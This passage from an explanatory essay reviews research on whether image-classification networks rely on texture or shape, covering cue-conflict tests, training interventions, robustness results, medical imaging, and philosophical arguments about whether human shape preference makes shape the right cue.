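where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give $1/9 \times 1/9$, or about 1.2%. A network that always answered "wolf" on seeing a certain patch of fur would get one picture of the pair right and earn nothing. Losing sensitivity to texture cannot raise the score either, which removes the main weakness of the shape-bias score.

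ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, or 12 pairs out of 72. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from pictures and text together, scored 77.8%. The two transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76.4% and 75.0%). The best of the 86 networks scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. All the top performers were transformers that had learned either from text or without labels.

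Doshi and colleagues used BagNets to test whether networks exploit the new edges that form where tiles meet. BagNets can combine information only within areas at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, so they can process every join but cannot relate distant parts of the animal. They scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, though they label between 41% and 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The joins are therefore unlikely to explain a score of 78%. The ImageNet results also show that a network can classify many photographs correctly with no view of the whole object.

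The researchers also restricted the connections between patches in a middle layer of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%. Its score dropped sharply when patches could draw only on their near neighbours, but hardly changed when they could draw only on distant patches. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range connections to recognise the animals, as one would expect if it were using the arrangement.

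Doshi and colleagues examined networks trained on stylised images, networks with adversarial training and sparse networks like Kayyam's. In each case the shape-bias score rose substantially, while the Configural Shape Score barely changed. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two scores was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A network that answers by shape in the cue-conflict test may just have become worse at recognising texture, or better at recognising local contours.

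The anagrams have limits too. They are paintings of animals made by an image generator, so a network trained on photographs may do badly partly because of the style. They also test only whether a network can use the whole arrangement when no other cue identifies the animal, not how often it does so with an ordinary photograph of a wolf.

### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

These results can be consistent with one another. Suppose a network can name 90% of animals from shape alone and 90% from texture alone, and gives the texture answer whenever the two disagree. Its shape-bias score in a cue-conflict test would be zero. In a suppression test, it would lose little accuracy when either cue was removed, because it could still use the other. If tested on one cue at a time, it would do equally well with both.

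Each test would be correct about a different property. Preference is which cue decides the answer when cues conflict. Reliance is how much accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on a cue. Sensitivity is how well a network can use a cue when that cue is available. Preference matters most for a cat-shaped purse made of elephant leather, reliance for a blurred photograph, and sensitivity for a line drawing. Jiang and colleagues explicitly distinguish preference from reliance, and Kim and colleagues insist on sensitivity.

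The claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture usually treats these properties as one, but the evidence is strongest for the comparison with people. On the same tests, standard ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave many more texture answers than people did when shape and texture conflicted, lost more accuracy when texture was smoothed, and were worse at recognising animals from the arrangement of their parts. The icons and the background texture probably exaggerated the first difference, but they cannot explain the other two.

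The evidence does not support the general claim that texture outweighs shape in these networks. ResNet-50 follows texture in the composites, is about equally sensitive to both cues in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, and relies more on one or the other depending on how the experimenter suppresses them. Much of this last disagreement is about whether local contours count as shape. Burgert and colleagues count them, whereas Kayyam and Doshi and colleagues hold that the important kind of shape is the overall arrangement. There is little disagreement about the overall arrangement, since nobody has found that a standard ResNet-50 uses it nearly as well as people do.

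Training can also change how a network balances cues, even when its design stays the same. When 36 image tiles were shuffled, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after basic training and 62% after modern training. On the anagrams, two vision transformers of the same size scored 24% and 78% after training on different data with different objectives.

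## What changes a network's preference, and whether shape helps

Training can change which cue a network prefers, as it can with infants. Researchers can usually move the preference a long way towards shape by changing the pictures a network learns from while keeping its design fixed. The evidence that preferring shape makes a network more reliable is much weaker. Many researchers expected it to, because noise or rain spoils a surface pattern more easily than an outline.

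### Repainted photographs

To make Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the surface appearance of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur roughly keeps its contours, but its fur turns into brushstrokes or flat patches of colour. Because the painting is random, the surface no longer helps to predict the image's label. The researchers used a different style-transfer method from the one behind their cue-conflict test, so a network could not do well on the test just by learning one method's quirks.

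To check that small patterns were no longer enough to classify stylised images, they trained a BagNet limited to areas 9 pixels wide. The correct label was among its five most probable labels for 70.0% of ordinary photographs and 10.0% of stylised ones. For an unrestricted ResNet-50, the figures were 92.9% and 79.0%.

Training ResNet-50 on the stylised pictures raised its shape-bias score from 22% to 81% but reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. What it learned still carried over fairly well. The correct label was among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 16.4% of stylised ones for a network trained on ordinary photographs. This comparison slightly favours the network trained on stylised pictures, because Geirhos and colleagues started its training from weights already trained on ImageNet.

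### Crops, colours and noise

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) used more natural changes to get much of the same effect as training on photographs repainted as artworks. They first tested whether shape is hard for these networks to learn. Their fairest test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with attention, the operation transformers use, left the shape-bias score about the same (20.2% against 23.2%). Both results cast doubt on Kayyam's claim that convolution produces the preference for texture.

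The preference for texture comes partly from a routine training step that cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece that small may show a cat's fur but not its shape. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

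They then distorted the colours of half the training pictures and added further changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

| Change to training | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
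| No crops below 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Kim and colleagues showed that a network's shape-bias score can rise just because the network has become worse at recognizing texture. That accounts for only part of the change here, because shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of the composites between the first row and the last, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

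The loss of accuracy came mostly from the last three changes. A network may be able to shift somewhat towards shape without losing accuracy. In another comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with colour distortion and blur scored 40.4% for shape and was slightly more accurate on photographs than an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.3% against 75.8%).

Networks that answer by texture also seem to hold a good deal of unused information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape category of a composite from the activity in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, and it was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues froze a trained network's filters and used stylised pictures to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift the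 filters' responses. The network's shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. Training can therefore change the preference partly by giving more weight to features the network already has.

### Imitating an infant's eyesight

Newborns have blurred vision, poor sensitivity to contrast and little sense of colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how all three improve between birth and age 25, and degraded a network's training pictures to match. The network gets blurred, greyish pictures early in training, and these sharpen as its simulated age increases.

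The contrast step treats a picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and deletes the weak ones. At an age of $t$ months it removes every wave whose strength is below

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture and $C_t$ is people's measured sensitivity to contrast at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose the constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$. As $C_t$ approaches 1 the threshold falls to zero, and the whole picture gets through.

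The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, it had a shape-bias score of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the infant schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and a version tuned mainly for shape reached 90%, within the range of human scores. These are medians across categories, so they are not quite comparable with the earlier figures. They also avoided very small crops, which, based on Hermann and colleagues' results, should have increased the ordinary network's shape bias too.

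Contrast mattered more than blur, the focus of most earlier work on infant vision. The network scored 73% with the contrast step alone and 41% with blur alone. Its preference for shape was also weaker when it was given the same degradations in a shuffled order.

Lu and colleagues note that the preference appeared at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to when children develop theirs. The parallel is loose at best, because the researchers chose how many months each pass through the data represents, and the children's preference concerns what a new noun refers to.

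The same networks did comparatively well on a test where shapes such as bicycles and teapots are hidden in the layout of a scene, such as a forest or a market. The version tuned for shape named the hidden shape in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures named it in only 14.3%, despite its high score on the cue-conflict test.

Large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, did not do much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the hidden shape in 21.2% of pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. Lu and colleagues' networks also had higher shape-bias scores in the cue-conflict test than any vision-language model in the comparison. Much newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. The instruction in the methods section asked only for one of ImageNet's 1,000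 labels, so a model that answered with the scene may have detected the shape but been given no reason to choose it.

### Corrupted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a preference for shape makes networks more robust, meaning that they cope better with distorted pictures. Their appendix contains the figures that cast most doubt on this. The test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. If $E_{c,s}$ is a network's error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

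$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},$$

and the overall figure is the average over the 15 kinds. A network as bad as AlexNet gets 100, and lower is better.

The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. The shape-bias scores for the last two come from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024), which tested the same networks. The last column is a standard measure of how well a system built on the network finds objects and draws boxes around them, and higher is better.

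| Training pictures | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on photographs | Corruption error | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Stylised only | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Both | about a third | 74.6% | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | about a fifth | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.1 |

The network in the second row has the strongest preference for shape but also the highest corruption error, the opposite of what we would expect if preferring shape made a network robust. The most robust network has a far weaker preference for shape, and the last one has a lower corruption error than the ordinary network even though it favours texture about as strongly. Training on both kinds of picture clearly taught the networks something useful that the shape-bias score does not measure.

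Despite its average, the network trained only on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary one on all three kinds of noise, with errors of 71 to 73 compared with 80 to 83. It did worse on other corruptions, such as changes in brightness (79.0 against 56.6) and zoom blur (90.9 against 79.9). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that blur increases its errors because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network depends on sharp edges.

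The stylised network also started from a lower accuracy, so a defender of shape could fairly argue for comparing how much accuracy each network loses. On a slightly larger set of corruptions, Gavrikov and Keuper measured accuracies of 41.1% for the ordinary network and 39.8% for the stylised one. The ordinary network kept 54% of its accuracy on clean photographs, and the stylised one kept 66%. The stylised network was more stable, but it was still right slightly less often, which matters more to a driver in fog. The network trained on both kinds of picture kept 63%, with less than half the stylised network's shape-bias score.

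### Separating shape from stylisation

Training a network on stylised photographs breaks the link between texture and label, which pushes the network towards shape, but it also exposes the network to a much greater variety of surfaces. Either effect could explain the improvement. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two by training on edge maps, which are white outlines on a black background, with no texture to rely on and no variety of surfaces.

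They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories. The final stage of training used ordinary photographs in every version. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers to 100 composites, the resulting shape-bias score, and average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Training pictures besides photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
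|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less accurate on corrupted photographs. The blended pictures gave the best accuracy on corrupted photographs, with fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge maps. All six networks were right about 87% of the time on clean photographs, so baseline accuracy cannot explain the differences.

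Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, and by that count the network trained on edge maps is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. The shape-bias score reverses that order because the stylised network almost never gave the texture answer. Their conclusion holds either way, since training on edge maps greatly increased the preference for shape on both measures without improving robustness.

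A hundred composites is a small sample, but the pattern held for larger networks and other designs. With 200 categories, training on edge maps before the stylised photographs raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures from 52.4% to 47.7%.

Mummadi and colleagues think the gain comes from varied pictures that still resemble photographs. Consistent with this, borrowing styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing from paintings. This explanation is less certain than the negative result, because edge maps differ from photographs in many ways besides their lack of variety.

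The same doubt applies to the networks with infant eyesight. Under severe noise, blur or bad weather, Lu and colleagues' network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and the contrast step contributed most to both its robustness and its preference for shape. We would expect this result whether the preference for shape made the network robust or training on degraded pictures produced the two effects separately.

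### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a general relation by comparing 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, all without extra data. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, on corrupted or unusually difficult ones, on sketches and other artistic images, and under adversarial attack.

The clearest result is that networks with higher shape-bias scores were less accurate on ordinary photographs. But Hermann and colleagues had found that, across 16 networks of different designs, the more accurate ones had higher scores. Better designs probably improve both accuracy and shape bias, so in a study that mixes designs, shape bias can appear to cause gains that came from the design.

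A network's shape-bias score predicts little about its accuracy on corrupted photographs. The most accurate network, trained on heavily altered photographs, had a score of 52% and was right 59.5% of the time. A network with strong adversarial training had a score of 72% but was right 28.8% of the time, well below the ordinary network's 41.1%. Among the networks with adversarial training, those with scores around 50% performed best on art and under attack, and performance declined at higher and lower scores.

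Gavrikov and Keuper conclude only that no single bias they measured predicts generalisation across all these tests. A preference for shape could still help in combination with something else. Their evidence is also correlational, and the adversarially trained networks used nearly identical training recipes, so some of the patterns may be due to those recipes.

### Sketches and object detection

The case for shape is strongest for sketches, because they have almost none of the textures found in photographs. The network trained only on stylised pictures was 16 points worse than the ordinary network on photographs, but it recognised 30.1% of ImageNet's sketches, compared with the ordinary network's 24.1%. Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between the shape-bias score and accuracy on artistic versions of objects when they left out networks with adversarial training. However, one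 of the three tests of artistic versions consists of stylised pictures, so the correlation is partly built in.

Even for sketches, a stronger preference for shape helps only up to a point. In Hermann and colleagues' table, accuracy on sketches stops rising once the shape-preference score reaches about 49%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe had a score of only about 20%, yet it recognised 31.2% of the sketches, slightly more than the stylised network.

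Networks with a stronger preference for shape were not consistently better at object detection, though shape seems as likely to help there, since the box around an object has to fit its outline. Adding stylised pictures to the training data raised the detection score from 70.7 to as much as 75.1, but the best detector preferred texture. The network trained only on stylised pictures had by far the strongest preference for shape, and its score did not improve.

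A defender could answer that the shape-bias score measures which cue a network prefers, while detection depends on how sensitive it is to shape. Training on both kinds of picture may have made the network better at using outlines, whichever cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. This is probably the best reply available, and it would explain the table. But the outlines would have to be local contours, because Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images barely improved a network's ability to recognise the overall arrangement of an animal.

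### Skin lesions

It is doubtful that shape should come first in many medical images. Gavrikov and Keuper warn against applying results about everyday objects to the detection of melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists examine a lesion's colours and fine structures, such as dots and streaks, as well as its outline.

Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, made versions of lesion photographs that kept only shape, only texture or only colour, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. Colour alone gave the best results. Shape was more useful than texture in one collection of photographs and less useful in another, even though the task was the same. Networks trained on the original photographs did badly when tested on any single cue, apparently because they had learned to use the cues together.

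A second experiment treated each picture as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and the phases give its position. Phases carry most of the information about edges and outlines, and some methods for making networks robust push them to rely on phase. When Lucieri and colleagues scrambled the amplitudes and kept the phases, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 92.0% on an easy set of ImageNet categories, but from 85.9% to 69.3% on a collection with eight kinds of skin lesion.

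Scrambling the phases lowered accuracy on that collection even more, to 52.9%, so outlines and edges matter for lesions too. But teaching a network to ignore amplitude would discard much more useful information with lesions than it does with everyday objects. Lucieri and colleagues report only that moving away from shape can improve skin-lesion classifiers in some cases.

Some of these classifiers may already neglect colour, the cue that doctors would add. Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, tested melanoma classifiers against a checklist that dermatologists use. The classifiers relied on a lesion's asymmetry and border, which are both aspects of shape, but not on the colour feature that dermatologists consider relevant.

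## Does human preference make a cue the right one

Preferring shape has had mixed effects on networks' accuracy in fog and on sketches, so developers can't justify the preference by those results alone, as dermatologists can justify looking at colour by the melanomas it helps them find. Much of the case for shape rests instead on the fact that people use it. Lu and colleagues, for example, describe the preference for texture as a signature difference between networks and people, and they count a network as reaching human level once it gives the shape answer as often as young children do.

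Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People recognise objects by shape.
2. The cue that people use is either the one the task intends or the one that generalises best.
3. A network should therefore recognise objects by shape.

Few researchers would apply this argument to every task, and Geirhos and colleagues make an exception for medicine. The evidence doesn't fully support either premise, even for recognizing cats and teapots, where the argument sounds like common sense.

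### Naming a new thing and recognising a familiar one

Much of the evidence that people go by shape comes from experiments in which a child sees an object called a "dax" and decides which other objects the word refers to. The dax stays in view, so the child only has to find the object that matches it in the right way. Recognising a cat is a different task, because she already knows the word and has to compare the animal with her memory of what cats look like. Someone could therefore apply every new noun to objects made of the same material and still recognise cats by their outline.

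*Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* tested both skills in the same 55 children, aged 18 to 24 months. In the recognition test, a child saw three grey foam models, each built from two to four simple solids, and had to find, for example, the hammer or the ice cream. The naming test was the usual one with a dax. Each test had eight trials, and a child passed by getting at least five right. Of the children who passed the naming test, 80% of those with small vocabularies also passed the recognition test, as did 70% of those with medium vocabularies and 92% of those with large ones. Of the children who passed the recognition test, only 33%, 50% and 75% of those groups also passed the naming test. The study also followed ten other children for up to six months, and only one passed the naming test before the recognition test.

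The two skills are related, but a child can recognise a hammer by its shape before she extends new nouns by shape. The recognition test also does not measure a preference for shape, because the grey models had no informative colour or texture to use instead.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, collected evidence closer to what is needed here by showing children pictures of familiar things with conflicting cues. They gave 52 children and three adults a selection of Geirhos and colleagues' composites, mixed with ordinary photographs. To explain the odd pictures, they told the children that someone had left the pictures in the sun and some had stuck together. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet, with no time limit. The table gives the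 results and those of three networks.

| Who or what answered | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| 21 children aged 4 to 6 | 87.6% |
| 11 children aged 7 to 9 | 90.9% |
| 12 children aged 10 to 12 | 93.5% |
| 8 children aged 13 to 15 | 93.2% |
| 3 adults | 96.7% |
| ResNeXt, trained on 1.3 million pictures | 25.5% |
| BiT-M, trained on 14 million | 57.2% |
| SWSL, trained on 940 million | 55.9% |

This is direct evidence about recognition, and it closes much of the gap. Even the youngest group answered mostly by shape. Huber and colleagues warn in a footnote that "shape bias" means something different in research on word learning.

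As in the original test, the outlines on the icons may have raised the scores somewhat, and the scores exclude answers that matched neither cue. That exclusion could matter for the youngest children, who recognised only 36% of the clocks in the companion experiments with undistorted grey photographs, compared with 97% for adults.

All the children in the study went to school in Bern, and none was younger than four, an age that the journal version of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* calls "already quite old by the standards of developmental research". Most children that age have been applying nouns to new objects of the same shape for some time. The study therefore doesn't show whether the children had learned to recognise things by shape, or whether children elsewhere recognise them that way.

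### What the task intends and what generalises best

Even if everyone recognises objects by shape, the people who set a task may not intend a network to do the same. They usually care about the answers and may have no opinion about the cue. An animal shelter that wants software to sort photographs into cats and dogs would be happy for it to use fur when a cat is curled up in the back of a carrier. The choice of cue matters to the shelter only if it changes an answer, and in ordinary photographs it rarely does.

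The claim that people use the cue that generalises best has more support. The four-to-six-year-olds did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. They had also learned from fairly little data. Huber and colleagues used children's waking hours and eye movements to estimate that a five-year-old has seen about 11 to 85 million distinct images.

However, some networks cope with distortion about as well as people do without preferring shape nearly as strongly. BiT-M was about as accurate on the badly distorted pictures as six- and seven-year-olds, and SWSL did similarly well. A network trained on 3.6 billion pictures matched the 13-to-15-year-olds, at around 65% accuracy. None of the three had a shape-bias score above 58%. They needed far more pictures than a child does, so shape may still help a learner with limited data.

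### A better cue that people missed

People can also go on using shape when another cue is more useful. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught adults to sort invented figures into five categories. Each figure was made of coloured patches arranged in five straight segments, and each category had its own shape, defined by the layout of the segments. Each category also had a second distinguishing feature. Depending on the experiment, this was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Twenty-five people took part in each version. They saw 300 training figures for a second each and learned after each answer whether they were right.

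In the most revealing version, every training figure had the second feature, but only 80% had their category's shape. The other 20% had their segments scattered at random. Someone who learned only the shapes would have to guess on those, so their best possible score was $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 84\%$, compared with 100% for someone who learned the second feature.

Malhotra and colleagues then showed people new figures that had only one of the two features. When the second feature was a patch, a segment's colour or the size of the patches, people did well with shape alone. With the second feature alone they scored between 18% and 24%, and guessing would give 20%, so they had apparently learned nothing about the better cue. The exception was the colour of the whole figure. In that version, 18 people relied on colour and seven on shape, and almost nobody learned both.

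A learner with no prior preference would have used both cues. Malhotra and colleagues built a statistical model of such a learner, which counts how often each feature value has appeared with each category. In a simplified version with five shapes and five colours, the probability of category $c$ for a figure with shape $s$ and colour $k$ is

$$P(c \mid s,k) \;\propto\; \frac{n_c(s)+1}{N_c^{\text{shape}}+5}\cdot\frac{n_c(k)+1}{N_c^{\text{colour}}+5},$$

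where $n_c(s)$ and $n_c(k)$ are the numbers of training figures in the category with that shape and that colour, and each $N_c$ is the number in which the feature was present at all. With 60 training figures per category, colour is present in 60 and shape in 48. For a new figure with the shape of category A and the colour of category B, A gets a weight of $\frac{49}{53}\cdot\frac{1}{65}$ and B gets $\frac{1}{53}\cdot\frac{61}{65}$. Each of the other three categories gets $\frac{1}{53}\cdot\frac{1}{65}$. B therefore has a probability of $61/113$, or 54%, and A has 43%. The learner leans slightly towards the more reliable cue and keeps the other in play.

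Competition from shape does not fully explain why people missed the second feature. In a further experiment with no consistent shapes, people learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly and the size of the patches moderately well, but scored no better than chance with the single patch or the single segment. Other participants did no better with these two features even when told what to look for and shown each figure for three seconds. They could presumably see the patches, because people in a pilot study could accurately point out where a given patch had been. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that memory is the limit, since the task may require comparing the colours of five segments from one figure to the next.

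ResNet-50 learned all four non-shape features and relied on them almost exclusively when they were more reliable than shape. The preference for these features remained when Malhotra and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network trained on stylised pictures. So a network can have a high shape-bias score and still lack the human tendency to keep relying on shape.

These experiments weaken the inference from what people use to what works best. People used shape where it was the poorer guide, possibly because it was easier for them to remember, and a network does not share that limit. The people missed the kind of feature developers want networks to ignore, since a coloured patch in a fixed place is a lot like surgical ink around a lesion. A learner who can't use such features is safe from many shortcuts, but could also miss a small and reliable sign of disease. The participants'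 reliance on shape was also partly reasonable, because shape was sometimes absent but never misleading, and 300 figures are very few compared with a lifetime of seeing objects.

### An accident of upbringing

The opposite argument starts from evidence that children learn to prefer shape. Given a different language, different surroundings or a few weeks of different games, a child who prefers shape might have preferred another cue, even though cats and cups would have been the same. Her preference is therefore an accident of her upbringing, and it gives no reason to think shape is the right cue for her, let alone for a network.

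This argument has the same gap as the one it attacks. The experiments with wifs and kivs changed how infants extended new nouns, but did not test whether the infants recognised dogs any differently afterwards. So even if the preference in naming depends on experience, the preference in recognition may not. Some evidence suggests that recognition also depends on experience. Lu and colleagues mention that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged, even after the cataracts are removed. But this is an impaired ability, and it doesn't show that the children prefer a different cue.

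The argument would also count against well-founded beliefs. Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because somebody taught them so, and in another century they would have learned the opposite. Dependence on upbringing is a problem only if the upbringing would have produced the same preference whether or not that preference was a good one.

### Green, grue and shape

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds raises the same issue for every habit of generalising. People expect emeralds they have not yet seen to be green, and nobody expects them to be "grue" (green before a certain date, blue after it), though both descriptions fit every emerald examined so far. As Buckner explains, which word looks like a trick depends on the words a person grew up with. "Grue" looks like one to us because its definition mentions a date, but anyone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before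 the date, green after it) could object to "green" for the same reason, since they would define it as grue before the date and bleen after it.

The cat-and-elephant photographs have the same symmetry. To someone used to shape, the texture rule amounts to "go by shape when the cues agree, and by texture when they don't", which seems to contain an arbitrary exception. Someone used to texture can describe the shape rule the same way. Appealing to simplicity doesn't help if each side finds its own rule simpler. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) makes a related objection to learning theory, which uses Occam's razor to answer Goodman and so assumes that the simplest hypothesis is most likely to lead to the truth.

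Goodman (1984) argued that a category is right because it is entrenched, meaning that people have adopted it for making predictions and kept using it. On this view, rightness "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment", and it doesn't matter how a category became entrenched. If so, the argument from contingency fails at the step from "accident" to "no reason", because there is no deeper standard that the preference could fail to meet. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, first published in 1965, argues that entrenchment does not solve the puzzle. Even if it does, it rules out strange properties like grue but doesn't favour shape over texture, because people have used "striped", "furry" and "wooden" to make predictions for as long as they have used "round".

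W. V. Quine argued in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that evolution fitted people's sense of similarity to the world around them. That argument gives surprisingly little support for treating shape as the right cue. Quine thought that colour dominates people's inborn sense of similarity even though it matters little in physics, and the adults in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments easily learned the colour of a whole figure. Quine also showed that going by appearance can lead to the wrong classification. A marsupial mouse looks much more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo.

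### Learning from the surroundings

Learning can do within a childhood what Quine thought evolution did over many generations. A child who mostly hears names for cups and spoons finds that shape goes with the name, while a child who hears more about fruit and yarn may find that colour or material does. Each has learned something true about her surroundings. People trust a thermometer because it would have given a different reading in different weather. If children's preferences vary with their surroundings in the same way, that variation is a reason to trust the preferences.

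There is decent evidence that children learn this way, at least about names. Infants began to rely on shape or function after a few weeks with objects named according to that feature. But this gives only narrow support for treating shape as the right cue. The children learned which things share a name, not which cue stays reliable in rain or on a hospital's new scanner. They also learned it in one environment, and it may not hold in others. Participants in Malhotra and colleagues' study kept using shape where another cue worked better, so an adult's preference may reflect her childhood environment more than the current task.

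People's preference for shape is therefore reasonable evidence that shape will work for a network that names household objects in a similar setting, but it is hardly evidence for one that labels satellite pictures. In either case, a developer who has pictures from the place where the network will be used can get better evidence by measuring how well each cue predicts the labels.

### What speakers decide

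A second reply to the argument from contingency is that a convention can be accidental and still binding. People in Britain could have settled on driving on the right, but a driver who does so there now is on the wrong side of the road. In the same way, if English speakers call every U-shaped thing a "dax", whatever it is made of, then a U-shaped sponge is a dax, and a network that classifies it as something else has made a mistake about English. If speakers of another language use a similar word for anything made of sponge, the network should classify by material in that language, which does not conflict with classifying by shape in English.

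This works well for invented nouns and for words like "circle". It works less well for "cat", because speakers use that word for a kind of animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), to call a kind natural is to say that it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests. If a vet found that an animal with a cat's outline and fur belonged to another species, most English speakers would stop calling it a cat. They treat the outline and the fur as signs that something is a cat. So speakers settle what "cat" applies to, but not which sign a network should use to find cats.

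The composites are an exception, because they do not show a real animal. What a picture depicts depends at least partly on what people see in it. If the label "cat" means "people would call this a picture of a cat", then people's answer is right by definition, and shape is the right cue wherever it determines that answer. Labels in this sense might suit a public image search, since its users are looking for pictures that they would call cats.

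Buckner describes a related experiment in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people nonsense pictures that networks had labelled as familiar objects. People could often guess the networks' labels. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what things look like much as people do, but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. We can say what the cat with elephant skin looks like, but there is no fact about what it is.

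### Cues for a purpose

According to Hacking's *Natural Kinds* (2007), Goodman claimed only that some kinds are relevant for particular purposes, and that nothing more general can be said. The facts that make a kind relevant can still be facts about nature. Applied to cues, this would mean that shape is neither right nor wrong until someone says what the labels are for. A fruit packer might use one camera both to separate pears from apples and to pick out the ripe pears. Shape is a good cue for the first job and colour for the second, and anyone can check this by examining the fruit.

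Both arguments are much weaker once we know what the model is for. The packer doesn't need to know which cue people prefer or whether they learned the preference. Likewise, a customs officer looking for elephant leather should not want a network that classifies by shape, even though people tend to.

Of the three replies, this one is the strongest, but it leaves a lot undecided. ImageNet has no single purpose, and neither does a general model that millions of people use for different things. A purpose can also be bad, as when a company wants to predict whom its prejudiced managers would have hired. Purposes depend on upbringing and circumstance just as preferences do, but people can give reasons for a purpose and argue about it, whereas a two-year-old cannot explain why she relies on shape.

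### A thought experiment with another baseline

Lu and colleagues set human level at 88%, which is the average for children aged four to six and matches the result from the 21 youngest children in Bern.

Suppose the researchers who made the composites had tested people who extend new nouns by material, and that these people carried the habit over to pictures, giving them a shape-bias score of 30%. The second assumption is a big one, because the Tsimane' experiments, for example, tested naming, not recognition. The table shows how far the four versions of ResNet-50 that Lu and colleagues trained on everyday categories are from this imagined baseline and from the 96% that adults scored in the real research.

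| Training | Shape-bias score | Distance from 96% | Distance from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 62 points | 4 points |
| Infant eyesight, mild | 70% | 26 points | 40 points |
| Infant eyesight, stronger | 83% | 13 points | 53 points |
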